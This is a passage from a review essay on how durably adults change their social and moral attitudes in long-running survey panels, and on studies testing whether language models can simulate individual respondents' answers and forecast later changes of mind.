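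Roughly speaking, the method looks at which of a person's three answers differs from the other two. For people with settled views, the odd one out is equally likely to be any of the three. Someone who changes once and stays changed might answer "support, support, oppose" or "support, oppose, oppose", so the odd one out is always first or last. If the middle answer is the odd one out less than a third of the time, some people are durably changing their views.

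The more than 500 questions in Vaisey and Kiley's abstract are the same 183 items as before, analyzed separately in each panel, which makes 536 datasets. For each dataset, they fitted four models with updating and two without, then compared the best of each kind. The model without updating did better in 71% of the datasets and the model with updating in 16%, while the remaining 13% were too close to decide.

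Of the 176 items that appeared in all three panels, 69 favored the settled model every time. Only three items, none of them attitudes, favored updating every time: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun result suggests that the method works, since a gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it. Vaisey and Kiley also tried a model in which nobody's baseline moves and the population average stays the same for four years. Even this model fitted acceptably in 83% of the datasets.

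The 71% figure measures how often the researchers failed to find convincing evidence of updating, not how much people updated. Analyzing the panels separately left fewer people in each test, which makes BIC more likely to favor the simpler model. Vaisey and Kiley note that tests on samples of this size can miss a small amount of durable change, and that adding or removing a few cases can reverse the result. On 58 items, BIC favored the settled model in at least one panel and the updating model in at least one other.

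### The case for lasting change

Most people don't marry, have a first child, lose a job or retire in any given four-year period, so if those events change people's views, a panel that short will mostly observe people between them. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, argues that this is why studies of short panels conclude that lasting change is rare after early adulthood.

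Slow change is also easy to miss over a few years. Suppose Anna moves towards accepting assisted dying by a tenth of a point a year on the seven-point scale. After four years she has moved 0.4 points, less than the typical noise in a single answer in the invented panel, so a method may detect nothing. After twenty years she has moved two points, which could turn an opponent into a supporter, and the noise in each answer is no larger than before.

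Lersch also objects to limiting the choice to these two models. In the active updating model, only the previous answer and new influences matter, so earlier experiences can't have delayed effects. But a childhood in an unhappy family may not affect someone's views on divorce until they have a family of their own. In Lersch's alternative, the life course adaption model, each person has a starting point and a straight line of change, with temporary fluctuations around it. People can differ from the outset, as in the settled model, and still move in their own directions throughout adulthood.

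Lersch compared his model with the settled and active updating models on 428 measures from six long-running panels in Australia, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the United States. The data covered between 3 and 36 years, with up to 18 waves. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, reports that Lersch's model fit best on 297 measures and the settled model on 112. The active updating model didn't fit best on any, and the other 19 were inconclusive.

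This is strong evidence that adults change, but the amounts were small. Edelmann and colleagues report an average change of about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years, which would be a tenth of a point on the invented panel's seven-point scale. Lersch describes lasting change as small relative to the stable differences between people, and finds that answers also fluctuate substantially from year to year.

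The two sides are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest. Kiley and Vaisey found at least some updating on most items, and Lersch found that about a quarter of his measures fitted a model with no lasting change. Edelmann and colleagues, who include Kiley and Vaisey, argue that researchers should estimate how much people change instead of asking whether they do. They combined both sides' data, covering 609 items, and used Lersch's straight-line model to divide the variation in answers into stable differences between people, lasting change within people, and fluctuation.

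Lasting change was nearly always the smallest part, typically 3% to 8% of the total. Stable differences made up 55% to 70% and fluctuation 22% to 37%. If we set fluctuation aside, the median item owed about 9% of the remaining variation to lasting change, and no item owed more than 26%. Their results for some General Social Survey items show how much questions differ:

| Question | Stable differences | Lasting change | Fluctuation |
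|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the executive branch | 56% | 17% | 27% |
| Letting incurable patients die | 72% | 12% | 17% |
| Abortion after rape | 77% | 11% | 13% |
| The death penalty | 76% | 11% | 13% |
| Morality of same-sex relations | 83% | 4% | 13% |
| Legalizing marijuana | 78% | 3% | 20% |
| Whether government should do more or less | 62% | 0% | 37% |

(Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.) The researchers fitted the lines to all of a person's answers, and lines fitted to three answers will follow some of the noise. The figures for lasting change may therefore be too high.

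The methods sometimes give different results for the same question. Kiley and Vaisey found updating on every gay rights item, including those on civil liberties. But on whether a gay person should be allowed to teach at a college, Edelmann and colleagues attribute almost none of the variation to lasting change. A researcher who relies on one method to pick questions for a backtest could end up with questions on which attitudes don't durably change.

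Edelmann and colleagues found some support for Lersch's point that longer panels show more change. When they compared each item's full series with the same series minus its final wave, the full series usually showed more change. Across different items, those followed for longer showed less lasting change, but they conclude that this is because the longest-running questions happen to cover subjects on which people change less.

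### Who is moving

None of these results shows whether many people move a little or a few people move a lot. *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data* (Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey, 2025) makes this criticism of the whole debate, including Vaisey's own earlier work. In the invented panel, durable changes have a variance of 0.2. This could mean that everyone moves by about 0.45 points, half up and half down, or that 5% of people move by two points and the rest stay where they are. Both produce the same correlations between waves and the same φ.

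In a backtest, a model would have to predict a small change for each person if everyone changes slightly, but if only one person in twenty changes their mind, it would have to identify that person, which is more impressive. An earlier draft of the article, by Vaisey and Keskintürk (2024), proposes simulating many populations that differ in how many people change and by how much, and checking which of them produce answers like the real ones.

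More waves also help. In the lecture *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, Vaisey (2023) described an analysis of people with up to 17 waves of answers. He counted someone as really changing if they crossed the midpoint of a scale once and didn't cross back, and as vacillating if they crossed more than once. This rule would work badly with three waves. If Anna's opinion is settled and she says "oppose" 80% of the time, she has a 32% chance of crossing exactly once and being wrongly counted as having changed. With 17 waves, the chance falls to 1.5%.

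In a second analysis, Vaisey fitted a straight line to each person's answers and counted those who moved by at least one point on a seven-point scale over 34 weeks. He called the one-point threshold arbitrary. Frequent interviews are good for identifying people who waver, but 34 weeks is little time for anything to change their minds.

It may be easier to predict whose answers will fluctuate than who will durably change their minds. In his dissertation, *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, Kiley (2021) looked for patterns in people's religious, moral and family beliefs in the National Study of Youth and Religion, and tested whether these predicted how much their later answers would vary. He found both stability and instability "somewhat predictable". A model could use such patterns to assign a higher probability of switching to people whose answers are likely to fluctuate, and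 its Brier score would improve even if none of them durably changed their minds.

### What causes durable change

Life events are central to Lersch's argument. In *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, Keskintürk (2024) tested directly whether people's political views change after marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment or retirement. He used 40 measures of political views from four panels in Britain, Germany and Switzerland. For each event, he compared how people's views changed afterwards with how views changed over the same period among similar people who hadn't experienced it. If everyone became more worried about immigration in a certain year, that change would not be counted as an effect of the event.

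The median effect was tiny, at 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.06 points on Anna's seven-point scale. Only seven of the 240 estimates were above 0.05. The main exceptions came after people started their first jobs, when their views on immigration moved by 0.08 to 0.10 and their trust in other people fell. These effects were generally larger among people with less interest in politics. On one question about opportunities for foreigners, the views of the least interested third moved by 0.13, while those of the most interested third didn't change.

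These are average effects, and averages can hide changes in opposite directions. A divorce might make one person more conservative and another less so, leaving the average unchanged. Keskintürk's results make it unlikely that a model could forecast much from the fact that someone had just married or retired. They don't show whether a model given much more information about a person could predict how the event would change that person's attitudes.

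Education may make people less likely to change their attitudes later. Edelmann and colleagues compared Americans with and without a bachelor's degree on the 183 General Social Survey items. On more than 80% of them, lasting change made up a larger share of the combined stable and lasting variation among people without a degree than among graduates. For political ideology, the share was almost four times as large. Graduates and non-graduates also differ in age, class and much else, so this doesn't show that college caused the difference. Edelmann and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Broćić and Miles, which found that graduate degrees in the humanities, arts and social sciences shifted people's moral relativism by about 0.2 standard deviations. This effect was modest, though it was the largest in the study.

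Age itself doesn't explain much about why young people seem more changeable. People may become less open to persuasion once they have formed their views, or they may meet fewer new situations after their twenties. Kiley and Vaisey found that older people update more on a few subjects, such as the care of aging parents, which suggests that people's circumstances can matter more than their age.

Public events and political leaders seem to have larger effects than private events, at least on some issues. Between 2006 and 2014, Barack Obama and other leading Democrats came out in favor of same-sex marriage, and some leading Republicans followed. Kiley and Vaisey had expected this to lead people throughout the population to update their views, and their results fit this prediction. But these were also years of campaigning and intense news coverage, so we can't tell from the panels how much of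 the change the politicians caused. Edelmann and colleagues cite more direct evidence, including a 2021 study by Slothuus and Bisgaard, that party cues can change people's positions on specific policies.

People also change parties to fit their views. Because respondents updated their party identification more than their ideology, Kiley and Vaisey infer that liberal Republicans tend to become liberal Democrats instead of conservative Republicans. A model could forecast some of these switches from a mismatch between a person's opinions and party. The change would be real and lasting, but it would be in the person's party allegiance and not necessarily in their values.

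### Choosing questions, people and time spans

If Kiley and Vaisey are right, a backtest that uses every question in a survey will mostly measure noise. The average of a person's past answers will be hard to beat as a forecast, and a model that predicts many changes of mind will usually be wrong. A researcher should therefore concentrate on questions where people do change, but choose them using only waves from before the cutoff, because selecting on later changes would leak part of the answer. It would also help to include a few questions on which people rarely change their minds. A model that predicts just as much change on those isn't distinguishing the two kinds of question.

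Some of the questions with the most change are unsuitable for testing predictions about values. A model that forecasts lower confidence in the executive branch after an election may only be predicting how Republicans or Democrats feel about a new president. Questions about personal finances have the same problem. Questions about abortion in specific circumstances, the treatment of incurable patients and the death penalty are better candidates, because they concern moral views and show more lasting change than most. Gay rights questions are also candidates, but much of the change on them was a national shift covered in any recent language model's training data.

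Which people to test a model on depends on the question. For political ideology, social trust and the treatment of terminally ill patients, Kiley and Vaisey's results support testing on people under 30. For Anna, who is 45, the best simple forecast of her view on treating terminally ill patients is the average of her past answers. A panel of young adults would give a model more changes to predict, but success with them might not carry over to older people, who may change less often and for different reasons.

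Lersch's results are a reason to test predictions over a longer time span. If durable changes in the invented panel keep accumulating at the same rate, with two years between waves, they make up 17% of the observed change over two years, 50% over ten and 67% over twenty. If people are settled, waiting longer won't help, because the durable share stays at zero. Long panels therefore offer a better chance of finding something to forecast, and they can also show whether people durably change on a given question. Tests on long panels also need a baseline that extends the line through each person's past answers. If people follow straight lines, as in Lersch's model, this baseline will predict some durable change without any understanding of its causes.

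The General Social Survey panels are too short to test predictions of durable change. They have three waves, so a cutoff after the second leaves only one answer to forecast, and one answer can't show whether a change lasted. A test needs at least two waves after the cutoff, and preferably several before it. The long European and Australian panels can provide both, though they repeat fewer moral questions than one would like. Across all subjects, Edelmann and colleagues had 183 items from the General Social Survey but only 30 from the Australian panel.

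The panel also has to be large. At the rate estimated above for the abortion question, a sample of 1,000 people would contain about 16 who durably changed their answer between two waves, along with roughly 100 others who switched for no lasting reason. A model that correctly identified half of the 16 would be predicting well, but with so few cases it would be difficult to rule out luck. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 160 people who durably changed their answer, enough to tell whether the model had done better than chance.

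## Simulating 1,052 people from interviews and surveys

Forecasting that someone will change their mind requires knowing what they think now. Park and colleagues tested how well language models can infer this from what people say about themselves. Real people answered the same questions twice, as a backtest requires, but only two weeks apart, and the researchers didn't score the models on predicting changes in the answers.

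### How the study worked

In the summer of 2024, participants talked to the AI interviewer for about two hours, then filled in a long questionnaire. The interview script came from the American Voices Project, in which sociologists interview a cross-section of Americans about their lives. Park and colleagues used an existing script so that they couldn't tailor it to the answers they wanted to predict. The script had 99 questions. After each answer, a language model either moved on or generated a follow-up, and each person got about 80 follow-ups.

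The questionnaire included 177 questions from the General Social Survey and a 44-item personality test. Participants answered it again two weeks later. Of roughly 1,450 people who finished the first round, 1,052 also finished the second, and the study covers only them.

Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, then answered the survey questions in each participant's place. The researchers gave it one of five kinds of information:

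- Demographics: age, gender, race, party and political ideology.
- Persona: a short paragraph the participant had written about themselves.
- Survey: the participant's other answers to the questionnaire.
- Interview: the full transcript.
- Interview and survey together.

The model never received the survey answers it was predicting. The researchers checked all 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions for overlap and dropped 27 survey questions, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay while they were growing up. Dropping them lowered the accuracy of the interview simulations from 72.4% to 69.4%.

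### What the comparisons show

The table gives the share of first-round answers that each method predicted correctly on the remaining 150 questions. The last column divides that share by the participants' retest agreement.

| Method | Accuracy | Relative to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.2% | 44% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Persona | 59.7% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
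| Survey | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Decision trees | 72.6% | 91% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% |
| Fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 95% |
| Participants' own retest | 79.5% | 100% |

Demographics (age, gender, race, party and ideology) made the model only 1.1 points more accurate than a rule that gives everyone the same answer. Interviews and survey answers together added another 12.4 points, so they gave the model a lot of information about individuals.

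Interviews and surveys did equally well overall, but interviews were better for predicting facts about people's lives and surveys were better for predicting attitudes. On 30 questions about social and moral attitudes, Park and colleagues measured agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Predictions from interviews scored 0.27, those from surveys 0.37 and those from both together 0.40, while participants' own retest scored 0.62. The interview script has no question about abortion, assisted dying or the death penalty, and participants stated or implied their answers to only about a quarter of the social and moral questions. Much of each two-hour interview was also redundant, since accuracy fell by only 2.3 points when the researchers deleted 80% of it at random.

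The decision trees are a standard machine learning method with no general knowledge of the world. Park and colleagues trained them separately for each question, on about 840 other participants' answers. The trees used each person's survey answers and demographics but no interview, and they did as well as the language model did with both the interview and the survey answers. When trained on only 200 people, they were about as accurate as the interview simulations. A language model's general knowledge can therefore replace a few hundred people's answers to a question, which is useful if nobody has asked the question before. In a backtest, however, researchers already have thousands of people's earlier answers, so a language model would lose much of this advantage.

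The researchers fine-tuned the smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers. This raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2% when the prompt included interviews and surveys. A version fine-tuned with only demographics in the prompt reached 62.2%, so the model needed both the extra training and detailed information about each person to reach 75.2%.

The retest figure of 79.5% is also the accuracy of the last-answer baseline over two weeks, and it was higher than any model's accuracy. A person's previous answer to a question predicted their next one better than a two-hour interview and more than 200 answers to other questions did. None of the models had that previous answer, though in a backtest they would.

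### Where the 85% figure came from

Park and colleagues first published the study in 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. Its headline result was that the simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later. Researchers still cite this figure, for example in *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which simulates reactions to Canada's national AI strategy.

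The simulations behind that figure used an older model, GPT-4o, with the interviews. They matched 68.85% of answers on all 177 questions, and participants matched 81.25% of their own when asked again, which gives a ratio of 0.85. Without the 27 overlapping questions, the simulations' accuracy is 65.6% and their ratio is 0.83. Claude Opus 5.5 raises the ratio to 0.88 with interviews alone and 0.92 with interviews and surveys. The current accuracy of 72.8% is therefore a better result than the old 85%, which is a ratio. The study averages each person's ratio, so its figures can differ slightly from those in the table.

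Dividing by retest agreement gives even crude methods high scores. Predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75%. A more informative measure is the share of the gap between that score and the retest score that a model closes. A model given both interviews and surveys closes 67% of the gap, and one given demographics closes 5%.

The problem is worst on questions where nearly everyone agrees. When the question was whether a policeman may hit a citizen who has verbally abused him, the GPT-4o interview simulations matched 94% of participants' answers, which was as good as the retest. But the correlation between simulated and real answers was −0.01, so the simulations did no better than chance at identifying which participants disagreed with the majority. On whether doctors may end the life of an incurable patient who asks for it, which is close to Anna's question, the ratio was 0.82.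 The correlation was 0.35, about half the correlation between participants' own two answers.

### Errors that look like forecasts of change

If a model is wrong about what a person thinks now, the error will look like a predicted change in a backtest. Park and colleagues measured several systematic errors that could have this effect:

| | Participants | Demographics | Interview and survey | Fine-tuned model |
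|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to participants' | 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Median size of experimental effects, relative to participants' | 1 | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

The simulated answers vary less than real ones. Suppose Anna's last answer was 1 on the seven-point scale and a model predicts 2 because it makes everyone's answers too moderate. A backtest would count this as a forecast that she will move a point towards accepting assisted dying. Such forecasts will often be right because of regression to the mean, so the backtest will overstate the model's ability to predict change. Some compression is normal in a good forecast, and the decision trees had a similar spread of 0.85. The demographic simulations compressed the answers much more.

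Simulated attitudes also fit people's politics too neatly. If Anna is left-wing on most issues but opposes assisted dying, a model may assume that she supports it. A backtest would treat this as a prediction that she will change her mind, although many people hold such mixed views for decades. Correlations between pairs of questions were 1.74 times as strong as the participants' in simulations based on interviews and surveys, 2.83 times in those based on demographics, and 1.45 times for the decision trees. Part of the difference comes from response noise, which weakens correlations in real answers but is mostly absent from simulated ones.

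The last row of the table comes from five psychology experiments, including one on whether people judge a harm to be worse when someone caused it on purpose. The simulations greatly exaggerated how much people's responses differed between conditions. If models also exaggerate how people react to real events, they will predict too many changes of mind after an election or a death in the family. However, the experiments measured immediate reactions to short texts, and five experiments are too few to be conclusive. The fine-tuned model avoided most of the exaggeration, but it had trained on other participants' responses to the same experiments.

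The simulations were also more consistent than people. When the researchers ran the interview-and-survey simulations twice for 200 participants, 95% of the answers were the same, while the participants themselves gave the same answer 80% of the time. So running a simulation of Anna many times would not show how likely she is to give a different answer. Asking the model for probabilities works better. Its probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that answers given a 20% probability occurred about 20% of the time. Their Brier score was 28% better than a forecast based on the overall distribution of answers. When the model had only demographics, the improvement was 3%.

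### A less favorable study

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found that detailed personal data barely helped a model predict people's responses. They used the *Twin-2K-500* dataset, whose 2,058 American participants had each spent about 2.4 hours answering 500 questions. They invited the same people to 19 new studies, on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and had GPT-4.1 predict their responses from their earlier answers. The researchers preregistered the studies and their 164 outcomes.

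The accuracy measure gives partial credit, so a prediction one point off on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. A model given only demographics scored 0.746, one given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random guessing scored 0.629. Across people, the twins' answers correlated with the real ones at only 0.20 on average, compared with 0.15 for the demographics-only model. The twins' answers varied less than the participants' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of the model with no personal information than to the participants' own answers.

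The twins were also better informed and more rational than their human counterparts. Peng and colleagues suggest thinking of them as "hyper-rational, quasi-omniscient versions of humans". In a backtest, this error would also look like a forecast. A model that assumes Anna knows how assisted dying laws have worked abroad may predict the opinion she would hold if she knew this, even if she never learns it.

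The two studies may differ for several reasons, including how they calculate correlations. Peng and colleagues point out that the 2024 preprint correlated each person's answers across questions, so a model could score well by predicting which questions get high answers from everybody. In the current version, the interview-and-survey simulations had a correlation of 0.45 across a set of economic games for each person, but only 0.11 across people within each game. On the General Social Survey, though, the correlations across people were at least 0.64, using a method that estimates the correlation between underlying attitudes. That method gives higher figures than an ordinary correlation, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference from 0.20.

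The choice of language model doesn't explain much either. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and others, and the best correlation was 0.23. On the other dataset, even GPT-4o reached an accuracy of 68.3% when given interviews and surveys.

The most likely explanation is that Peng and colleagues set a much harder task. Park and colleagues predicted General Social Survey answers from other answers to the same survey, along with interviews that covered politics and religion. Peng and colleagues predicted reactions to unfamiliar material, mostly from personality tests, reasoning problems and economic choices. When they trained a conventional machine learning model on up to 650 people's responses to each new question, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The earlier answers therefore contained little information about the new ones, whichever method the researchers used.

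Park and colleagues repeated several of Peng and colleagues' tests on their own data. Their demographic simulations showed the same weakness, agreeing with a model that had no personal information 75% of the time and with the person only 61% of the time. Simulations based on interviews and surveys agreed more often with the person (73%) than with that model (64%). Outside researchers can apply for the survey answers, but the interviews remain private. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behavior.

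A backtest on a panel is closer to Park and colleagues' task, because the panel repeats its questions and the model has each person's earlier answers to the same questions. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that predictions may be poor when a panel contains little about the attitude in question.

### Two weeks is too short for change

The simulations predicted answers from the first round, which participants completed after their interviews. These predictions estimated people's current views, and the second round served only to measure how consistently people answered.

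The two-week retest also contained very little durable change to predict. Park and colleagues compared their retest correlations with Hout and Hastings's reliability estimates for 131 of the same questions. If many people had durably changed their minds, the correlations should have fallen below those estimates. They were higher on 108 questions, perhaps partly because people remembered their first answers. So most of the roughly 20% of answers that differed between rounds were probably noise, and the retest could hardly have shown whether a model can predict durable change.

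The researchers also divided 121 questions into three groups by how stable people's underlying attitudes had been over two years in the General Social Survey panels. Relative to the retest, the simulations were about as accurate on the least stable questions (0.92) as on the most stable (0.91). The simulations could identify people's current views even on subjects where views tend to change, but this doesn't require predicting who will change or in which direction.

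In a backtest, a simulation like this could estimate Anna's attitude at the cutoff date, the baseline suggested earlier. Researchers could also ask the 1,052 participants the same questions again in a few years. The 2024 interviews would give a model far more information about each person than most panels do, but the sample is small. At the rate estimated earlier for the question on abortion after rape, only about 17 participants would have durably changed their answer.

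## Predicting the same people's later answers

Few people durably change their minds in two weeks, so Park and colleagues could test only how well a model estimates people's current views. Panels that run for months or years give people more time to change, and researchers have begun to simulate individual members of such panels. None of the four main studies below gives a model a person's earlier answer to a question and then scores whether the model predicts a different later answer, though some come closer than others.

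### Two tasks on a Dutch panel

Jia and colleagues used people's answers to each of the LISS panel's two kinds of questionnaire to predict their answers to the other. In the core task, the model was given a person's answers to one-off surveys and predicted their 2023 answers to the core studies, which cover subjects such as health, work, religion and politics. In the one-off task, it was given their core answers and predicted their 2023 and 2024 answers to one-off surveys, which cover narrower topics such as new forms of democratic participation. All the answers given to the model dated from before 2023.

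If Anna were a panel member, the core task might require a model to predict her 2023 answers about religion from her answers to a 2019 survey on care for the elderly.

The researchers sampled 500 people for each task, matching the panel on age, gender and type of household. Within each of these groups they chose the people who had answered the most questions. This gave the models plenty of evidence, but these people may answer more consistently than the rest of the panel.

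GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 made the predictions using four versions of each person's prompt, or persona. These ranged from background variables alone to a written profile plus the most relevant past answers. GPT-5.4 wrote the profile, which described the person's values, reasoning style and other general tendencies in up to 1,500 words. For comparison, GPT-5.4 also answered every question with no information about the person.

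The table shows GPT-5.4's results.

| What the model received | Core: exact matches | Core: weighted F1 | One-off: exact matches | One-off: weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 47.8% | 0.306 | 44.5% | 0.303 |
| Background variables | 50.7% | 0.392 | 44.6% | 0.358 |
| Background and profile | 52.1% | 0.419 | 45.5% | 0.373 |
| The same, plus answers with similar wording | 52.9% | 0.434 | 45.1% | 0.373 |
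| The same, plus answers with similar meaning | 53.1% | 0.436 | 45.2% | 0.374 |

A model that always picks the most popular answer scores lower on weighted F1 than on exact matching. Weighted F1 scores each answer by combining precision, the share of the model's predictions of that answer that are correct, with recall, the share of people who gave that answer whom the model predicts correctly. It then averages these scores, weighting each by how many people gave that answer. If 70% of people say "yes" and a model predicts "yes" for everyone, it gets 70% exact matches but a weighted F1 of only 0.58, because it correctly predicts none of the people who said "no".

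Gemini 3 Flash did best on the core task, with 53.6% exact matches and a weighted F1 of 0.444. Personal information did more to help identify who gave the less popular answers than to increase the overall number of correct answers. The gains were modest, however. More than half of GPT-5.4's improvement in exact matches came from the background variables, and years of survey answers added only 2.4 percentage points. On the one-off task, even the full persona raised exact matches by less than one percentage point.

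### Easier topics and easier people

The personas came closest to the real spread of answers on family and household, politics and values, and religion and ethnicity. They did worst on personality and on social integration and leisure. Jia and colleagues suggest that the easier topics depend on stable characteristics, while the harder ones depend on people's daily experience and how they see themselves.

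This is only partly encouraging for a backtest. A backtest needs questions about politics and values, but if answers to these are easy to predict because people's views are stable, there will be few changes to forecast.

Accuracy barely differed by age, gender or type of household. It depended much more on how people answered. Personas did well on questions where most respondents agreed and for people who usually gave common answers. In the one-off task, Gemini 3 Flash reached an F1 of about 0.75 for the most conventional fifth of respondents on the fifth of questions with the least disagreement. Its score was lower on more divisive questions and for less conventional respondents.

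As in Park and colleagues' study, such errors could look like forecasts in a backtest, in this case forecasts that unusual people will adopt the majority view.

The models also did poorly at reproducing combinations of views. Jia and colleagues grouped respondents with similar answers, did the same for the personas, and compared the two sets of groups. On the core task, agreement was close to chance for nearly every persona and model. A model that gets these combinations wrong will struggle to predict changes that result from a mismatch between someone's opinions, such as a liberal Republican becoming a Democrat.

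### The comparison with people's previous answers

The core task doesn't test whether a model can predict change, because its evidence and targets come from different questionnaires. A model that does badly on it can still be useful in a forecast, because a forecaster with access to the panel would know the person's earlier answer and wouldn't need to infer it.

Neither the paper nor its appendix reports a baseline that repeats each person's last answer. Jia and colleagues also leave out simple rules such as giving everyone the most common answer to the target question. The appendix explains that they want to know whether personas could stand in for a survey that hasn't been run yet, when there would be no real answers to use. That is a good reason to exclude anything calculated from the 2023 answers, but not to exclude the previous wave, since the core studies repeat their questions and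 the earlier answers were already on file.

A simple rule, such as repeating each person's answer from the previous wave, might have beaten the personas. In Park and colleagues' study, people's own earlier answers matched their later ones more often than any model's predictions did. The Dutch questions are different and the gap between waves is longer, so the same may not hold here. But the best persona was wrong nearly half the time, so repeating the previous answer would do better unless nearly half the answers changed between waves.

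### Turning the Dutch study into a test of change

Researchers could study change using Jia and colleagues' existing predictions. They would compare each prediction for 2023 with the person's real answers to the same question in 2023 and in the last wave before the cutoff. The prediction should fit the 2023 answer better if it anticipates a durable change, and the earlier answer better if it only reflects the person's earlier position.

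The invented panel shows the size of the difference. These are the mean squared errors of two ideal forecasts:

| Forecast | Error against the earlier answer | Error against the later answer |
|---|---|---|
| True attitude at the earlier wave | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| True attitude plus the coming durable change | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Because the personas never saw the earlier core answer, noise in that answer can't have influenced the prediction and made the earlier answer look like a better fit than it is. Real personas also misjudge people's attitudes, but as long as these mistakes are unrelated to the coming changes, they add the same amount to the errors against the earlier and later answers and don't bias the comparison.

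This is a demanding test. A model that accounted for 40% of the variance in durable change would have real foresight, but its predictions would still fit the earlier answer better than the later one. A more sensitive test would need a new run in which the model predicts each person's answers in both waves from the same record. Researchers would then correlate the difference between the two predictions with the change in the person's real answers. Even perfect foresight would give a correlation of only 0.41 in the invented panel.

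A full backtest would also put people's earlier core answers in the prompt and require the model to beat the simple baselines described earlier. It would need later waves as well, and LISS has run for long enough to provide them. *Identifying Unmeasured Confounders in Panel Causal Models* (2025), for example, uses LISS data on attitudes to immigration from 2008, 2014 and 2020. Cost is not a serious obstacle either, since Jia and colleagues' whole experiment cost about $3,000 in model fees.

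Leakage would be harder to deal with, because all three models came out after 2024 and their training data may include news from the period they were predicting. This matters more when testing predictions of change than when inferring someone's position from their other answers.

### Telling a model what date it is

A forecast of change has to depend on the date, because someone asked about the pandemic in April 2020 and again in January 2021 was answering in very different circumstances. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Yufei Zhang and Zhihao Ma tested whether dates affect models' predictions, using the American panel with 16 waves over those ten months.

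Their main test used the tenth wave, on 8 August 2020. Each digital twin predicted some of a person's answers from their other answers in the same wave, including those about the pandemic and the year's protests. Accuracy was mostly between 75% and 80% across four models. These scores include partial credit for near misses, so they aren't comparable with the exact matches in the Dutch study.

Zhang and Ma then repeated the test with 12 different prompts, some with the correct date and some with no date. Half of the prompts described the state of the pandemic in detail, including the 4,952,718 reported cases and the restrictions in force in each state. Some prompts replaced COVID-19 with an invented "BEIGUO pandemic", and a few of these moved it to 2008 or 2079 but kept the real figures.

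Accuracy hardly changed across the prompts for three of the models, staying between 76.5% and 77.0% for DeepSeek V4-Flash, 76.7% and 77.1% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, and 78.4% and 78.8% for Gemma 4. Only gpt-oss-120b did noticeably worse with invented events and past dates, its accuracy falling to between 73.6% and 74.9%. The researchers also ran DeepSeek V4-Flash on all 16 waves, with and without the date and a description of the pandemic at that point. Neither addition consistently improved its predictions.

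### Why the date made so little difference

Zhang and Ma conclude that the models can recognize dates but make little use of them. When asked, the models could usually identify the date and events in the prompt, but this information didn't affect how well they predicted people's answers. The researchers suggest that training on texts from many periods may blur the differences between those periods. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) points to a related weakness in how models represent cultural change in whole countries.

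Another possibility is that the answers hardly changed. If Anna would have given the same answer in April and August, a model that ignores the date can predict it just as well. Zhang and Ma found that dates made no clear difference to predictions of a personality test either. The models were probably right to ignore the date there, since few people's personalities change much within a few months.

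We can't tell from the accuracy figures which reading is correct, because they compare each twin with the real person within a single wave. They don't measure how much that person's answers had changed since the previous wave. Accuracy can also stay the same when predictions change, if a new date makes some more accurate and others less.

The design may explain much of the result. The twins had answers from the same wave, which already reflected whatever had happened by then. If Anna says in August that she has stopped worrying about the virus, the prompt includes that answer whatever date it gives. Even the prompts set in 2079 included people's real answers about COVID-19 and an instruction to stay consistent with them. A model was arguably right to rely on those answers instead of an impossible date.

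So this study is weak evidence that models can't take account of time. A better test would give the model only Anna's answers from April 2020 and ask it to predict her answers in August and the following January. Researchers could then compare how much the predictions changed with how much people's answers changed. Unchanged predictions would be a problem only if people's answers had changed, so the test should include some questions on which they clearly did.

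Such a test would have to avoid leakage. Zhang and Ma recommend using models with known training cutoffs. Other researchers have applied this approach to group-level opinion about the pandemic.

The test also needs a check on how much a model's answers vary when nothing has changed. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* reports that when several kinds of simulated respondents were asked the same questions twice, they moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases. Real people did so in 8.1% of cases over ten days. A researcher who ran such a simulation once for April and once for August would therefore find a lot of apparent opinion change even if the date had no effect. Running the April version twice would show how much the answers differ without a change of date. The size of the problem depends on the method, and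 the personas that the paper proposes switched sides in only 7.4% of cases.

### One wave from a long German panel

Kinzinger and Hartmann used only the 2023 wave of the German Socio-Economic Panel, so their study did not predict later answers. They predicted 500 people's answers to 183 questions from the same people's answers to the rest of the survey. The best version was 78.8% accurate, again with partial credit, and the best correlation between predicted and real answers across people was 0.59.

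Much of that accuracy required no personal information. One of the models, Qwen 3, scored between 65% and 66% without any details about the person, and 76.2% with the full record. Only about seven of the 183 questions dealt with attitudes, values or personality, while many more concerned migration, housing and work.

The most useful result for a backtest is that all three models, when given a person's full record, predicted more accurately from a list of the original questions and answers than from a written summary. The difference was as much as 9.8 percentage points. Summaries lose detail, as in the case of one woman who was asked about getting annoyed when other people take attention away from her. She chose "does not apply at all", the lowest of several options, but her summary said only that she does not get annoyed.

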